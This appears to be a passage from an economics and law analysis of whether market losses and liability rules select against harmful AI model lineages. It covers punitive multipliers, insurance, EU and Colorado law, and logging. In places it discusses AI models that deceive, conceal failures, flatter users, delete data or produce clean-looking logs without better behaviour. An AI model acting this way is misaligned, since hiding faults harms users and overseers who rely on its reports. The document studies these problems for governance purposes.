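The comparison does not show that a company is more likely to be penalized when there is no human in the car to blame. Both companies lost permission to operate, and Arizona acted faster than California. The states also had different rules. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for approval before testing, while California had issued permits that it could suspend on listed grounds.

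Cruise's incomplete account may have mattered at least as much as the fact that its car had no driver. Another driver had caused the first collision, and if Cruise had shown the whole video at once, it might have been able to agree on a software fix and keep its cars on the road. This is speculation, because the DMV acted on safety and misrepresentation together and never had to say whether either would have been enough. But the misrepresentation was a second offence, which the DMV could punish without settling how unsafe the cars were.

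The suspension worked through both terms of the Price equation. It took Cruise's cars off the road immediately, and the DMV made any return conditional on correcting the deficiencies. KQED reported that the order did not apply to Waymo, Cruise's rival in the city, so Waymo could keep its passengers and take on Cruise's. But Fortune (2019) described the effects of the Uber crash as spreading across the self-driving industry, so Uber's rivals shared part of that penalty. Even a penalty on one company selects against a trait only if its rivals lack that trait. The DMV's order does not compare the two companies' software, so it does not establish whether a Waymo car would also have tried to pull over.

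Penalties can also arrive too late to select against harmful lineages. Suppose half of a market's lineages are harmful and courts eventually fine every one of them in full, but 40% of them have fixed the fault by the time the fines arrive. Harmful lineages are now 30% of the market, and all of them pay. The other 70% are harmless, but two in seven of them also pay, for a fault they no longer have. Net attribution is then about 0.71, even though the courts never blamed the wrong company. In late 2019, Uber's testing was still confined to its one-mile loop, more than a year after it had software that would have avoided the crash in its simulation. There may have been good reasons for this caution, but by then the restriction was no longer removing the original fault. The threat of a late penalty may still be what makes a developer act early.

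### What share prices can reveal

Cases like these show that companies can lose business after an accident, but not how much of the loss a typical culprit bears. Economists usually study this with an *event study*. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved on a given day if they had followed the market as usual, subtract that from the actual change, and do the same for its rivals. If the culprit's shares fall by 5% more than expected and its rivals' by 4%, investors expect most of the damage to be shared. If the rivals' shares rise, investors probably expect customers to switch.

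A large one-day fall proves little without that comparison. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters reported that an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. But Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before, and investors may have been reacting to the new competition. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, so its share price is a poor measure of how many people use one model.

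Two studies from 2026 have some of what an event study would need. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three public databases into a set of 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two-thirds come from an OECD monitor that groups news reports. The study separates each system's providers from its deployers, as an event study would have to, because a deployer can lose customers without the model's developer losing any. However, it uses the incidents to examine what companies disclose about AI risks, not how incidents affect their sales.

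*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) does use share prices. It sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 into four kinds of AI risk, such as misinformation and threats to privacy and security. It then tests whether companies whose shares move with news about each kind earn different average returns, and finds that they do for at least one. This is evidence that investors care about some AI risks, but the method measures exposure to news that affects many companies at once. A company can be highly exposed without having caused any incident, so the result doesn't show whether companies that cause incidents lose ground to their rivals. Neither study estimates how much a developer loses when its language model fails, or how long the loss lasts.

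Research on ordinary product recalls addresses the question more directly. In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders of companies that recalled drugs or cars lost far more than the direct cost of the recall, and that shareholders of competing companies lost money too. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls with corrected data and found little evidence of such losses. A later study of the 2007 toy recalls found that manufacturers that had recalled nothing also lost sales.

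If AI incidents resemble these recalls, rivals may well share the penalty, and selection depends on how much more the culprit loses than they do. Recalls are also an easy case for attribution, because the announcement names the product and the manufacturer. At best, such studies estimate how strongly buyers and investors react to a known culprit. They don't measure how often the culprit becomes known, and their usual window of a few days is too short to show whether customers stay away.

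### Developers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich would object that a focus on market share misses how AI changes, because the evolution of a technology is less like natural selection the more intelligent designers direct it. They define domestication by who controls reproduction, and GPT-5 exists because people decided what to train, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. They also point out that nuclear power became safer even though critics had expected competition to erode its standards. If developers can breed faults out on purpose, a weak selection differential may hardly matter.

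The table of correction rates supports this argument, but Boudry blurs the two terms of the Price equation when he applies the argument to deception. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he writes that deceptive behaviour seems to reduce fitness because AI labs retrain their models and select against it in later releases. Retraining is a correction, not a loss of fitness, so it works only on faults that the developer has found and wants to remove. Lost sales can make a fault less common even if its developer has never noticed it.

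Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned about evolvable AI, make a similar distinction in the abstract that The Living Library reproduces. In *breeder scenarios*, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In *ecosystem scenarios*, selection arises from an open environment without such control. Boudry accepts the distinction and agrees that ecosystem scenarios would be dangerous, but considers today's AI fully domesticated.

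Today's market has some features of both. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace every copy in a day. But if it has published a model for anyone to download, fixing the next version doesn't change the copies already in use. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, argue that models in such settings are easy to copy and modify, and that many different users shape which versions spread. They add that platforms may favour models that hold people's attention or evade filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding, carried out by many breeders with different tastes. He compares attention-seeking AI to cigarettes, whose harm comes from companies pursuing profit and not from blind evolution.

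The break-even rule does not depend on intentions. If a model wins more customers by holding people's attention, that is a private benefit whether or not anyone planned it. Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### What a breeder needs to know

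Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will be able to judge complex systems only by their visible behaviour, and such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about the underlying genetics.

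His answer shows that breeders can succeed without understanding the mechanism, but not that they can remove a fault they have never seen. A dog that bites easily will probably show it at home. But suppose a coding agent destroys data in one of every 10,000 jobs. A developer that tests it on 1,000 jobs has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 30,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Boudry and Friederich themselves give an example of the danger: potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene.

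Customers provide far more trials. A million deployments that each do one job a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily. If users blame themselves, the developer may never hear of them, so misattribution can hide a fault from the developer as well as spare the lineage a penalty. But if users recognised and reported only 1% of the failures, the developer would still receive about one report a day. A few reports with complete logs might be enough to find the cause, even though a returned share of 0.01 would be far too low for selection to work in the running example.

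A developer can also learn from a failure without being penalized for it. Anthropic found its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police in its own logs and said it was changing its training, though no court or customer had forced it to. An accident investigator can help a whole industry learn in this way by telling companies what failed and leaving liability to the courts.

Even when a developer knows about a fault, it also needs a reason to fix it. With a fix, the lineage loses the trait's private benefit and avoids only the penalty that would have returned to it. Below break-even, a developer that cares only about growth will leave the trait alone even if it fully understands the fault. A more conscientious developer might fix it anyway, but the market would then slowly move towards the developers that didn't.

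The breeding objection is strongest for faults that bring no benefit and much weaker for habits that customers reward. Nobody wants an agent that deletes files for no reason, and a developer that learns of such a habit will usually remove it unless the repair is expensive. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Flattery was probably only one of their reasons for liking it, but a developer that sells to the public can't ignore such preferences for long. Boudry and Friederich largely allow for this, since they expect competition to make a technology safer only where consumer demand, regulation or liability rewards safety.

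Uber's brakes fall between these cases. According to Fortune, Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to make erratic driving less likely, so the dangerous design had a benefit. After the crash, Uber removed the restriction and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so the change may have had fewer drawbacks than it would have had at 45.

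## Can larger penalties or better records make up for weak attribution?

If courts seldom identify the developer responsible for a failure, they can make it pay more when they do. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation for the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under their rule, which is the standard one in economics, total damages should equal the loss divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. A developer held liable for one in four of its failures would then pay four times the loss each time, so its average payment per failure would match the harm it causes.

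### Multiplying the penalty

Suppose penalties are multiplied by M and none are misdirected. The expected penalty on a harmful lineage then rises from aL to MaL, and the fitness difference becomes b − MaL. In the running example, with a returned share of 0.1, the trait spreads when M is 1, breaks even when M is 2, and returns to the full fitness difference of −0.08 when M is 10.

Courts can multiply the damages they award but not the business a developer loses when customers leave. If customers and courts each account for half of the returned share, courts would have to triple damages to reach break-even and multiply them by 19 to restore the full difference.

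American law leaves little room for multipliers that large. Punitive damages generally require malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A punitive award of nine times the loss, plus the compensation itself, totals ten times the loss. That is just enough when the returned share is 0.1 and too little when it is lower. Since 2007, juries have also been forbidden to use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, even though a multiplier has to cover that harm.

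In the Tesla case, punitive damages raised the amount the company owed from about $43 million to $243 million, or 5.7 times its share of the compensation. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that multiple would be right for a company that escapes liability about 82% of the time, though juries don't normally use the rule.

### Multiplying the mistakes

A multiplier also increases the penalties paid by developers that courts blame by mistake. The fitness difference is then b − MnL, so the multiplier applies to net attribution, not just the returned share. The next table keeps the returned share at 0.1 and the harmful share of the market at one half. In the last two columns, courts also misdirect a twentieth of the penalty to harmless lineages, which lowers net attribution to 0.05. Changes in the harmful share are in percentage points over one period.

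| Multiplier | Change, nothing misdirected | Change, m = 0.05 | Fitness of harmless lineages, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.37 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.990 |
| 5 | −0.76 | −0.13 | 0.975 |
| 10 | −2.08 | −0.80 | 0.950 |

With these mistakes, breaking even requires quadrupling the penalty rather than doubling it. If the penalty is multiplied by ten, harmless lineages lose 5% of their deployments each period for failures they didn't cause. If harmful lineages make up two-thirds of the market, the same rate of misattribution reduces net attribution to zero, and no multiplier can help. Once net attribution is negative, larger penalties make the harmful trait spread faster.

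Png's 1986 analysis of wrongful findings paired higher damages with a subsidy, because higher damages also drive careful firms out of an activity. An equal subsidy for every developer would stop harmless lineages from shrinking, but harmful lineages would receive it too, so the fitness difference between them would stay the same.

### One multiplier for everyone rewards concealment

Courts could apply the same average multiplier to every defendant or estimate one for each case. According to *Deterrence and Damages*, the two approaches deter differently because better behaviour usually also lowers the probability of punishment. With an average multiplier, a developer that improves causes less harm and is less likely to pay for the harm it still causes. With a case-by-case multiplier, the penalty rises as the probability of punishment falls, which cancels the benefit of being punished less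 often.

A developer can also lower the probability that its failures are traced by hiding them. In the earlier example, investigators traced half of the crude deceivers' failures but only a tenth of the careful ones'. The average was 0.3, so a penalty multiplier based on it would be about 3.3. Crude lineages would then expect a penalty of 0.167 and careful ones 0.033. Both amounts exceed the private benefit of 0.02, so both kinds of deception would decline. But careful concealment would now reduce a lineage's expected penalty by 0.133, compared with 0.04 without the multiplier, so developers would have more reason to invest in it.

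Case-by-case multipliers of 2 and 10 would give both kinds an expected penalty of 0.10, so concealment would not reduce it. But the multipliers would be hard to set, because a court would have to estimate how likely a failure was to go unnoticed when it sees only the failures that somebody noticed.

### Developers that cannot pay

A developer is *judgment-proof* if it owns too little to compensate everyone it harms. Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of it from studies of environmental liability.

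This limit sets a minimum for net attribution. Suppose a harmful lineage has a probability y of causing a serious failure in each period. For the expected full penalty to be L, each failure must cost the lineage L/y, or ML/y with a multiplier. If one penalty can reduce fitness by at most K, then ML can't exceed yK. The trait declines only if nML is greater than b, so selection needs

n > b/(yK)

The next table uses the example's b of 0.02 and an invented K of 0.5. With this K, even a ruinous judgment removes only half of a lineage's deployments, perhaps because the developer's creditors sell the model to a company that keeps running it.

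| Serious failures by a harmful lineage | Largest possible expected penalty | Lowest net attribution that works |
|---|---|---|
| Every period | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| One period in 5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| One period in 10 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| One period in 25 | 0.02 | 1 |
| One period in 50 | 0.01 | None |

Large penalties can therefore make up for weak attribution when failures are frequent, but not when they are rare and enormous. In the last row, the trait would still spread even if courts identified every culprit and took everything it owned.

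Bankruptcy affects deterrence and selection differently. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid doing more harm. The company's line of models still ends if nobody takes over the model. This cap on losses may also favour developers with few assets, since they have less to lose. In 1990, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies had become more common in hazardous industries as liability grew, which suggests that larger firms were moving dangerous work into companies with few assets.

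A legal duty to carry insurance can help, because the developer then pays regular premiums instead of owing more than it can pay after a disaster. But premiums select against a harmful trait only if insurers charge harmful lineages more, since a flat premium penalizes all lineages alike. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives an example from American nuclear power, where the government set its indemnity fees by multiplying each plant's maximum output by a fixed number, so operators could not lower their fees by running their plants more safely.

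### Charging for disasters before they happen

After some AI disasters, there might be no company able to pay damages, or no court to order them. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes collecting part of those damages in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm related to an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened. Weil combines this with *strict liability*, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, and with insurance requirements that increase with a system's dangerous capabilities.

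The proposal raises y in the last table. Suppose a disposition causes a disaster in one period out of 50 but a related minor failure every period. Penalties for disasters alone can't stop it. If courts charge for the disaster risk each time a minor failure occurs, the lowest workable net attribution could fall to 0.04.

This depends on the minor failures and the disasters having the same cause. In the discussion under his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expect few warning incidents, and that they might eliminate those incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes basing punitive damages on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right quantity, but a jury would struggle to estimate it.

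Trout raises four objections:

- American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so may violate due process.
- Harms that correlate with uninsurable risks may be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised and would vary widely.
- The signal to developers would be so noisy that they might find lawyers a safer investment than safety.

The third and fourth matter most for selection, since both add chance variation.

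Trout's alternative is a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks, and a scoring rule would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. To stop developers from understating their own risk, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Each developer would then gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks, which could misdirect penalties. Trout would limit this by making independent experts the vast majority of respondents. The fee would also depend on the computing power used to train a model. If it depended on little else, a harmful model and a harmless one trained with the same computing power would incur the same fee.

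van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give liability a smaller role, mainly as a supplement to regulation. They point out that somebody whose bank password a criminal steals with an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the core problem directly. If the returned share is the product of noticing, tracing and responding, the bank customer's case is the harder one for Weil, because punitive damages increase only the response.

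### Where each liability rule sends the cost

Under *negligence*, the default rule in American law, a developer pays only if the victim proves that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge the developer's conduct rather than the model's disposition, so if a careful developer's model still causes harm, the developer pays nothing and the victim bears the loss.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence but would let a victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaves much as a person committing a crime would, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. This would tie liability more closely to the model's disposition.

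Strict product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from their defective products even if they were careful. Manufacturers therefore avoid fewer of the costs of that harm, but victims still have to show that the product was defective.

When several parties share the blame, another rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, a poor defendant 98% and a rich one 1%. If each defendant owes only its own share, the rich one owes $1,000 and the victim may never collect the other $98,000 from the poor one. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from the rich defendant.

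| Rule | Who bears the loss | Likely effect on selection |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim, unless somebody was provably careless | Much of the penalty leaks |
| Strict product liability | The maker of a defective product | Less leaks, if victims can prove the defect |
| Joint and several liability | Any liable party with money | Less leaks to victims, but wealth affects who pays |
| Relative fault | Each party in proportion to its fault | As accurate as the jury, with unpaid shares leaking |

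Joint and several liability can misdirect blame if the party with money built a harmless model. It can also help selection indirectly, because a company that pays for a failure of the AI agent it bought has a strong reason to find out which model was responsible, recover the money and switch suppliers.

Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for parties that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They also tested whether jurors would change their findings after learning how the rules turn percentages of fault into money. Participants rarely moved a finding across a threshold that changed who had to pay. This is mildly reassuring, since a rule that led jurors to alter their findings would make attribution less accurate.

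Other proposals would return less of the cost to developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers from liability for customers' misuse if a private body overseen by the government certified them. Certified developers would then not bear the cost of misuse, even when a different model would have refused the request. Selection against models that are too willing to help would depend on whether certifiers could recognise them.

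### The new European and Colorado laws

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

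The disclosure rule should raise the returned share, because developers hold most of the evidence. But it covers only evidence the developer has, so a company that never kept logs has none to disclose. Presumptions will probably produce more correct findings and more wrong ones. They help selection only if they raise the expected penalty more for harmful lineages than for harmless ones.

Several other provisions affect who pays:

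- Liable companies can each owe the full amount, and they can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer. This could include some companies that fine-tune other developers' models.
- A developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The cost of an undetectable disposition could therefore leak.

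The directive also excludes many of the losses that AI agents cause. It compensates people, not companies, and doesn't cover data or property used only for professional purposes. If a coding agent deletes a company's customer records, the company has to rely on its contract or on other law.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado courts hearing discrimination claims over automated decisions must divide blame between the system's developer and the company that used it, according to their relative fault. The law covers systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a 2024 AI act.

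The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* limits a developer's liability to uses that it intended, advertised, contracted for or otherwise supported. This resembles the earlier test of whether a loss is due to the model or its user, though a model may behave badly in a use its developer never planned. The act generally voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. Without that rule, a powerful developer could use its contracts to pass the whole cost back to its customers.

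Until 2030, the state's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix seems possible. A developer that fixes the problem in time avoids this penalty, so the rule encourages correction rather than causing lost deployments. The act gives individuals no new right to sue.

### What better records could add

Better records can raise the penalty on harmful lineages while lowering it on harmless ones, which a penalty multiplier cannot do. In the earlier market, with a returned share of 0.1 and a misdirected share of 0.05, a sixfold penalty lowers the fitness of each harmful lineage by 0.06 and each harmless one by 0.03. At the original penalty, records that raised the returned share to 0.3 and ended misdirection would lower the fitness of harmful lineages by 0.03 and leave harmless ones unaffected. The fitness difference is −0.01 in both cases.

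The best evidence on logs comes from tests by Chen and colleagues, in which complete records raised the accuracy of naming the responsible agent from 54% to 66%. In a market of three equally common lineages, one of them harmful, with each agent running on a different lineage, that gain would raise net attribution from 0.31 to 0.49 if investigators examined every failure. If they examined only one in five, it would rise from 0.06 to 0.10, still below the break-even level of 0.2. The penalty multiplier needed to reach break-even would fall from 3.2 to 2.0, so logs and larger penalties work best together.

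Logs need to identify the model. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual AI systems that would let others look up information such as a system's history of incidents. To help the market select against harmful models, an identifier would have to show which model and version was acting. It would also have to be difficult to forge, or a harmful agent could use a rival's name. Colorado has a limited version of this, in which consumers who receive an adverse decision can learn the system's name, version number and developer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Identifiers are a plausible remedy, but nobody has shown how much they improve attribution in practice.

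Voluntary reporting misses many incidents even in medicine, which has a longer record of it than AI does. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If AI failures went unreported at the same rate and only reported ones led to penalties, the returned share would be at most 0.06, and breaking even would require a penalty more than three times as large.

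Protecting people who report can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2001, Denmark made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and largely exempt from punishment. The air traffic service received nearly 1,000 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Exempting AI developers in the same way would help them learn more about their faults, but it would also remove the penalty that selects against those faults.

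In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed a compromise in which injurers who report themselves pay slightly less than their expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose a developer that hides a failure has a 10% chance of paying ten times the loss. Its expected penalty equals the loss, so it does better to report if reporting costs slightly less than that. The right lineage then bears almost the whole loss, and courts rarely have to impose the tenfold penalty. The compromise works only if the developer knows about the failure and believes the threat of the tenfold penalty is real.

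Independent investigators can find faults that developers miss or would prefer not to report. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Litigants can still use much of the factual evidence. A similar body for AI could publish which model failed and how.

### What records cost

Records detailed enough to explain a failure often contain users' private conversations or a company's confidential files. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. OpenAI objected that the order compromised its users' privacy. Short retention periods and restricted access reduce the risk to privacy, but people discover some failures only after the logs are gone.

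Developers also want to protect trade secrets. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that secrecy at AI companies can make their safety claims difficult or impossible to check, and argues that better documentation would improve safety and reduce costs. The EU directive lets courts keep trade secrets confidential during a case. This protects the developer but may prevent customers and other victims from learning what the court learned.

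A more serious problem is that liability can discourage developers from looking for faults, as Ramakrishnan argues. Suppose courts always award ten times the loss, and a developer's internal tests would raise the chance of liability from 10% to 50% if a victim obtained the results. Running the tests would then raise the developer's expected payment from one times the loss to five times, unless it fixed the fault. A developer that expects the fix to be expensive may prefer not to run them. Courts could reduce this problem by lowering the multiplier for developers that keep good records. In this example, lowering it from ten to two would keep the expected payment at one times the loss.

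Training may also make a model's logs cleaner without improving its behaviour, as in Google's small run. Investigators would therefore do better to rely on records of an agent's actions, such as the commands it ran, than on its own explanation of them.

### If developers paid for everything

Making developers pay for every loss would bring the returned share close to 1, but users would have less reason to be careful. Suppose a user can spend $5 on backups that cut the expected loss from an AI agent's mistakes from $10 to $2. If the developer pays for all losses, the user saves $5 by skipping the backups, and the developer can expect to pay $8 more. Splitting losses equally doesn't solve the problem, because the backups would then reduce the user's expected losses by only $4, which is less than they cost.

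The usual legal answer is to make the developer pay only when the user took reasonable care. A user who skips the backups then faces the whole $10, so making backups is worthwhile, and the developer still pays the remaining $2 for careful users. The EU directive similarly allows a court to reduce a victim's compensation for the victim's own fault. But the rule depends on courts being able to tell careless users from unlucky ones.

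How much care users would give up is uncertain. The closest evidence may come from American states that adopted no-fault car insurance, which limits drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. A 2001 study by David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss linked it to more fatal accidents, but another study that year, by David Loughran of the research organisation RAND, found no such effect. Drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a reason to be careful that someone delegating a spreadsheet to an AI doesn't have.

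Careless use would also make harmful models harder to recognise. In the earlier file-deletion example, a harmless model deleted important files in 10 of every 1,000 jobs and a harmful one in 30. If careless instructions added 30 failures to each, the rates would be 40 and 60. The difference would still be 20, but the harmful model would fail one and a half times as often as the harmless one instead of three times. The harmless model's developer would also pay for four times as many failures as before.

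Full compensation could even weaken the market's own response. A customer who loses a day's work to an AI agent has good reason to try a different agent. If the developer promptly pays for the lost day, the customer may stay, and the lineage keeps a deployment it would otherwise have lost.
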